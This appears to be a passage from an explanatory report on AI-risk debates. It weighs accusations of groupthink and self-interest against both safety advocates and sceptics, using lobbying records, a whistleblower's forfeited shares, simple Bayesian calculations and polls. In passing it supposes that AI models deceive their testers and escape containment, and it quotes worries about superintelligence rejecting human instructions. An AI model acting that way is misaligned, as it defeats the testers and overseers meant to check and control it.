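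*Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (Scorah and Petras, 2026) describes the organisations that try to hold AI companies to account as underfunded and fragmented, with a shared mandate "driven by mission rather than profit". An effective altruist might describe AI safety in the same words. A sense of mission doesn't make the accountability organisations wrong, so it doesn't make effective altruists wrong either.

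Accelerationists show some of Janis's symptoms almost openly, including belief in the group's own morality and a hostile picture of its opponents. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists patron saints, including Verdon's pseudonym, and enemies, including the idea of existential risk. It says that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls such deaths a form of murder. However, manifestos exaggerate by design, and this one's readers may hold milder opinions.

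Sceptics range politically from Trump to left-wing academics, but their agreement is less impressive than that diversity suggests, because their reasons are incompatible. Many ethics scholars think AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do, while accelerationists expect AI to transform the world and welcome it. If the first group is right, the second is badly wrong about the technology. The number of sceptics is therefore weaker evidence for their shared conclusion than it would be if they had reached it from the same view of what AI will be able to do.

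Among the sceptics, the superforecasters do best on these tests. They recorded their predictions and could describe the opposing case accurately, and they still thought the risk deserved attention.

### What the origin of a belief can show

Even if critics could establish the whole charge of groupthink, it would not follow that AI is safe. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. The Economist similarly says that critics of effective altruism find it easier to "play the nerd than the ball".

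The charge of groupthink could at most cancel the evidence that the community's agreement provides. A reader might give the main argument for existential risk a 5% chance of being sound, then learn that a large community accepts it. If the community would be three times as likely to agree if the argument were sound as if it weren't, the odds rise from 5:95 to 15:95, a probability of about 14%. If the reader then discovers that the members would have agreed in either case, their agreement is no longer evidence, and the estimate returns to 5% rather than to zero. A reader who had studied the argument and given it a 30% chance without considering how many people accept it has no reason to change that estimate.

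Sankar's complaint that the prophecies came before the technology has the same limit. People who worried about superintelligence in 2002 had few observations to support their confidence. But a prediction deserves more credit if people made it before the evidence arrived. If models now deceive their testers and escape containment in ways that people described twenty years ago, the early date counts in those people's favor. It will also count against them if the later and worse parts of the prediction don't happen.

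A belief's history can give a layperson one good reason to be more cautious about the arguments for it. A community that has spent two decades improving the case for a conclusion will have a persuasive case whether or not the conclusion is true, and most readers will have met few people as practiced at arguing the other side. Vendrov couldn't win the arguments at Anthropic, but he was a junior employee debating colleagues who had rehearsed them for years. Losing such a debate is weaker evidence of being wrong than it feels at the time. A reader in that position does better to find the best reply from someone outside the community and see which steps of the argument survive it. The same applies after hearing the accelerationists' case.

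## Charges of self-interest and how to weigh them

People caught in groupthink believe what they say, but critics who accuse AI companies and safety researchers of self-interest usually suspect that those groups would call AI dangerous whether or not they believed it. This accusation has at least four versions, which concern different people, and evidence for one can count against another.

### Four accusations

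**Advertising.** Brian Merchant, then a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, argued in March 2023 that apocalyptic warnings from AI companies work as marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds too powerful for businesses to ignore. This explains the warnings only if customers and investors take danger as a sign of power and executives expect to gain more by impressing them than they lose by frightening everyone else. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar complaint in May 2025. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes him accusing Amodei of using the most sensational version of each concern to grab headlines. Sacks called losing control of superintelligence a legitimate worry, but saw no evidence to justify so much alarm.

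**Shutting out rivals.** Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Andreessen (2023) had made the same charge that June in *Why AI Will Save the World*, under the heading "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". The economist Bruce Yandle coined "Baptists and bootleggers" to explain why bans on Sunday liquor sales lasted. Baptists supported the bans on principle, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. Andreessen's Baptists are sincere missionaries for a moral panic, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, and his bootleggers are those who take advantage of it. The charge assumes that regulation would cost small companies more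 than large ones, and that the large ones are issuing warnings to bring about regulation. Sacks has pressed it hardest. In August 2026 he said that the federal testing body Amodei and Hassabis wanted would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

**Grants and status.** Andreessen also suspected some of the Baptists, writing that anyone who draws a salary or grants for spreading panic about AI is probably a bootlegger too. On this view, risk researchers would lose income and standing if the fear faded. Amuse on X adds that Tallinn, whose fund supports several groups that promoted Coxon's thread, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021.

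**Escaping blame.** The linguist Emily Bender calls talk of doom a distraction from harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. In 2023 she, Gebru and two colleagues responded to the open letter calling for a pause by saying that people should worry about the companies' exploitative practices, not imaginary "powerful digital minds". Ng similarly argued in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that the time regulators spend on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons takes away from work on privacy, transparency and antitrust rules, which would be less convenient for technology companies. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* goes further, calling the political work done by stories about superintelligence "very intentional".

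Critics accuse AI companies of wanting to shut out rivals, which would be a reason to welcome regulation, and of wanting to escape blame, which would be a reason to avoid it. Both accusations could be true if the companies want strict rules about distant dangers and lax ones about privacy or copyright. If so, their lobbying should show that pattern.

### Who warned before they had anything to sell

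Marketing can't explain where the fear came from. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described machines that design ever better machines, and added that humanity would be safe only if the machines were docile enough to tell us how to control them. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) answers the writer Ted Chiang, who had traced the worry to Silicon Valley. It credits the modern version to Bostrom, then at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, and notes that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before any technology tycoon did.

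Some of the executives also voiced concern about AI before they had chatbots to sell. In February 2015, ten months before he helped launch OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2016, while working at Google, Amodei co-wrote a paper on accidents in AI systems. But OpenAI needed donors and recruits before it needed customers, and fear of what others might build helped it find both. Executives may also have kept repeating a belief they already held, and repeated it more loudly, because it was good advertising.

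The events of September 2026 are hard to explain as marketing. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, had publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. Saying this a few weeks before a stock-market flotation would be an unlikely way to attract investors. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Congress in 2024 that people in policy debates often treat human-level AI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while the companies' scientists and engineers pursue it as a serious goal.

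Grants don't explain where the fear began either, since there was hardly any money for work on AI risk when Yudkowsky and Bostrom took it up. People who join the field today have more to gain, but a good machine-learning engineer can usually earn far more at an AI company than at a nonprofit that criticises one. The accusation is more plausible for people whose skills are worth little outside the field, and for those who care more about status than money. Tallinn, as an investor in Anthropic, would lose if the groups he funds damaged the company but gain if they brought about rules that suited it.

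Open Philanthropy funded the eight-week debate in which sceptics put the existential risk from AI at 0.12%, and the published account gave their reasoning as much space as the other side's. A funder that needed people to be afraid would be unlikely to pay to publicise reasons for calm. This is only one project, but evidence of this kind can test the charge of self-interest, unlike a list of who funds whom.

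### What the companies lobbied for

| Date | Measure | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | EU AI Act | OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems like its own should not count as high-risk |
| May 2023 | A US agency to license the most powerful models | Altman proposed it to the Senate |
| 2024 | California's SB 1047, requiring safety tests and allowing lawsuits over catastrophic harm | OpenAI and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
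| May 2025 | Government approval before release | Altman told the Senate it would be "disastrous" |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53, requiring safety plans and incident reports | Anthropic endorsed it |

OpenAI's record doesn't fit the theory that it wanted to shut out rivals. A company with that aim should have backed SB 1047, the strictest of these American bills to reach a governor's desk, but OpenAI opposed it. The record fits the accusation about blame better. In June 2023, a few weeks after Altman signed the statement on extinction, TIME revealed OpenAI's European lobbying, which concerned duties that would have applied to products already on sale.

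The charge of shutting out rivals fits Anthropic better, since it has supported actual bills. But SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues, so neither would have affected start-ups much. Ng and Andreessen's firm opposed SB 1047 because they feared it would make anyone who released an open model responsible for what strangers did with it. This is the most serious version of the capture argument, because a rule that applies equally to all developers can still put a heavier burden on those who give their models away. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues likewise warn in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that limits on open release could make it harder to prevent monopolies.

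Anthropic has also campaigned to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, lists Amodei's lobbying of the Commerce Department, his newspaper article and his testimony to Congress. The restrictions hold back Chinese companies, whose open models compete with Anthropic's closed ones. When critics called those models tainted by intellectual property theft, Sacks said the label would cripple American open-source developers and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He may be right about the effect, but a company sincerely afraid of an AI race with China would want the same restrictions, so Anthropic's support for them doesn't show which motive is at work.

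Amodei's call for a general slowdown has the same problem, because the leading company keeps its lead if everyone slows down equally. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports a post in which Sacks called the plan regulatory capture and a cartel, and told the companies to go ahead and slow down, since they didn't need Washington's permission. This challenge is fair to a company that could slow down alone, but less fair to companies that want to do so together, because Kommersant's *Politico* notes that an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could look like collusion and break American antitrust law.

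If talk of extinction was meant to protect AI companies from blame for present harms, it hasn't worked very well. The EU still passed its law on AI's current uses, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. In experiments, headlines about extinction did not make people worry less about present harms. Agüera y Arcas, who argues that the extinction story distracts regulators, is a vice president at Google, so if Google benefits from the distraction, he is arguing against his employer's interest.

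### When warnings became expensive

Signing one sentence about extinction in 2023 required very little sacrifice from the companies. Since then they have more often had to choose between acting on their warnings and making money. Within two years, Altman went from proposing licences to saying that requiring approval before release would be disastrous, as OpenAI's revenue grew and Washington turned against regulation. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Olson adds that Anthropic recently refused to let a British government agency test its latest model, and doesn't appear to have many more safety staff than its rivals.

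The evidence from September 2026 is mixed. Altman told Fortune that going public that year would be inadvisable for OpenAI, mainly because of safety concerns. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) reports that the company had been expected to raise at least $60 billion. Postponing that would be a sacrifice, but Globes acknowledges that OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway. Anthropic, which had issued the louder warning, continued with its IPO.

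Many critics think that people who believed the warnings would stop working on AI. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," Sacks told CBS News, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Richards and colleagues apply the same reasoning to researchers in general. They infer that most researchers must privately think extinction very unlikely, on the grounds that most would not want to end AI research or put it under controls like those on nuclear weapons.

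Continuing to build AI doesn't prove that someone is insincere about its dangers. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of enormous benefits, and carry on. Anthropic says it keeps building because careless companies will catch up if careful ones slow down. Someone who believed this would behave much as Anthropic does, but so would someone who only wanted to get rich. Olson calls the reasoning unfalsifiable and objects that, under that logic, nothing could make the company stop. Anthropic's decision to keep building is therefore only weak evidence against its sincerity, and its stated reason doesn't count as evidence in favor.

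### Coxon's shares

Economists call an action a costly signal if someone who was only pretending would lose too much by taking it. Coxon's resignation is the best-known example in this debate. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. Staff must stay six months before their shares vest, and he left after four, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. If he had stayed two more months, he would have owned shares in a company that was about to go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

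Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, did something similar when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* points out that most people who have left AI companies over safety did so after years on the job, when their shares had already vested. Those people may be just as sincere, but outsiders learn less about their motives from their departures.

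Coxon's loss makes it very unlikely that he was trying to raise Anthropic's share price, but it doesn't rule out other selfish motives. He still owns shares in OpenAI, though he accused that company too, and he also became famous. Wilcox writes that a communications firm was seeking interviews for him, and Amuse on X notes that the Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before his thread appeared, so somebody had arranged the coverage. A sincere person with an urgent message would also prepare publicity.

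We can't tell from any of this whether Coxon is right. People have given up far more than shares for beliefs that turned out to be false. A whistleblower's sacrifice is most useful as evidence when he is reporting something he saw, because then we mainly need to know that he isn't lying. Coxon told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He was forecasting what competition would do to the industry, and he could be honest about that and still be wrong.

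### What the sceptics stand to gain

Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, would sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down, and limits on exports to China directly cost him sales. But Nvidia also stood to gain from the success of Anthropic, a company issuing the warnings. Nvidia was already an investor, and Globes mentions a report that it was in talks to put $10 billion into Anthropic's flotation.

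Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which gives him a good reason to want light regulation. He has also been open about his political purpose, saying he wrote "Why AI Will Save the World" because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023). Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capitalist, criticises him for psychoanalysing people who worry about AI and barely addressing the risk. Both men invest in technology, so their disagreement shows that investors' interests don't determine their opinions.

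Leading the Future, the political fund that Andreessen and Horowitz helped to found, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another early backer, so one of the leaders of a company that warns of extinction was paying to defeat politicians who wanted to regulate it. He and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main fund supporting Trump. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports regulation and is unconnected with Politico's pollster. Viral Trends Report's *Poll* (2026), which reprints a Politico article, describes AI and cryptocurrency groups together spending millions on the midterm elections while the public remained uneasy about both industries.

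The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI while he advised the president on it. He disputed the account and said he had followed the ethics rules. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he called the public's reaction to the warnings a panic, and he has suggested that political actors have an incentive to amplify fear in an election season. That is plausible, but politicians who have staked their economic record on AI investment have an equally good reason to play down the danger. Sacks isn't quite a sceptic himself, since he has called training a superintelligence to feel free to reject human instructions "a recipe for Frankenstein".

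Researchers can also profit from doubt. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company that develops an alternative to language models, so he now promotes his own product when he says that language models are a dead end. But he had been saying so for years before he had anything to sell, and anyone who accepts that defence for Yudkowsky and Altman should accept it for him too.

### Doubt as a political tool

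In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, asked whether companies might use doubt about superintelligence as the tobacco industry had used doubt about cancer. He called scepticism "politicized" if someone expresses it in public for a purpose other than improving understanding of the subject. A sceptic can intend a single remark both to improve understanding and to serve another purpose, and may also be right.

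Starting in the 1950s, tobacco companies tried to persuade officials and the public that the science was unsettled, so regulation would be premature. They didn't need to convince scientists. Fossil fuel companies later did the same with climate change, and ExxonMobil publicly cast doubt on findings that its own scientists had confirmed.

Baum found no campaign like this about superintelligence in 2018. Sceptics weren't buying advertisements, and most of them argued politely in journals. Only two of 45 projects to build human-level AI dismissed concerns about its risks. But he saw hints of political motives. Some academics had reason to play down grand predictions because earlier hype had cost the field funding. In 1973, for example, a critical report led Britain to slash its support for AI research. Technology executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, also had an interest in making software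 seem harmless.

He thought that such a campaign could work even better for AI than it had for tobacco. The scientists who understand AI best are often the ones building it. He compared this to leaving research on smoking and cancer to agronomists who grow tobacco. Doubt about superintelligence was already common among computer scientists with no ties to industry, so a company could borrow their arguments. The uncertainty would also be hard to resolve, and some of the companies that might build superintelligence control the platforms where people get their news.

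The large sums Baum looked for have since arrived, but the tobacco comparison still fits badly. Leading the Future opposes regulation without necessarily disputing the science. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, and adverts against him attacked his past job at Palantir. By the mid-1960s researchers could show that smoking caused cancer, so tobacco companies were casting doubt on something known. Nobody can show that superintelligence would kill people, and much of the doubt about it is reasonable. AI executives have also signed a statement that their technology might end humanity, and no tobacco executive signed anything similar about cigarettes.

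Baum also considered the opposite strategy, in which a company could express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, as polluters advertise their care for the environment. The company could also praise its own safety while casting doubt on its rivals', which is close to what critics accuse Anthropic of doing.

### How much a warning should count

Suppose a speaker would warn us with probability 0.9 if the risk is real and 0.6 if it isn't, perhaps because the evidence is confusing and honest people often get it wrong. Hearing the warning multiplies the odds that the risk is real by

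0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

Someone who gave the risk a 10% chance of being real (odds of 1 to 9) should now give it about 14% (1.5 to 9).

Suppose next that the speaker's company profits from fear, and that half of the people who don't believe in the risk would warn about it anyway. The two probabilities become

risk real: 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95

risk not real: 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80

The warning now multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the estimate from 10% to about 12%. If everyone in the speaker's position would warn regardless, the estimate stays at 10%.

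Suppose instead that warning costs the speaker a fortune. People who don't believe in the risk keep quiet, and only a third of those who do are willing to pay. The probability of a warning falls to 0.3 if the risk is real and 0.2 if it isn't, so the multiplier returns to 1.5. The sacrifice removes the discount for self-interest, but it doesn't make the speaker a better judge of AI. The multiplier would be higher if people were more willing to pay when they had better evidence. If half of the believers would pay when the risk is real, and still a third when it isn't, the multiplier is 0.45/0.2, or 2.25, and the 10% becomes 20%.

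The same calculation applies to people who dismiss the risk. Suppose a chip maker has a 95% chance of calling the risk nonsense if it isn't real and a 90% chance if it is. His dismissal should lower the 10% estimate only to about 9.5%. If he warned us instead, against his interest, the odds would double and the estimate would rise to about 18%. All these probabilities are invented, and people who already distrust Amodei or Huang will choose less generous ones. But they would still have to explain why they discount one man's statements for self-interest and not the other's.

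### How the public judges motives

Americans are more willing than many commentators to believe that AI executives' warnings are sincere. According to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, about half of respondents to Politico's September poll thought the executives sincerely believe their warnings that AI could destroy humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were a marketing strategy. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, calls the doubters a loud minority.

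Believing that someone is sincere is different from trusting them. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked about the leaders of AI companies later that month, 45% of adults had no trust in them at all and another 29% had not so much. Only 3% had a lot. In the same poll 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so the two groups must overlap by at least

73% + 74% − 100% = 47%

Nearly half of American adults, at a minimum, both share the fear that AI executives have expressed and distrust those executives. These views are consistent, because people who think a technology could be deadly have more reason to worry about who controls it, and less reason to trust someone who keeps building a product he says might kill them. This combination of fear and distrust helps explain why 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

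Many people seem to have come to fear AI without the executives' influence. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that respondents supported six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An argument that they should worry because others had issued warnings did not persuade them.

The distrust extends to the industry's political influence. In a survey by Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, 42% thought events that bring executives and policymakers together gave the companies undue influence, while 35% saw a chance for policymakers to hear the industry's concerns. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* let Americans answer in their own words, and several praised Anthropic for its stance on military and surveillance uses of AI. A 75-year-old woman from New Jersey thought many of the companies were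 trying to do good things, but expected them to cut corners on safety because "profit is their bottom line".
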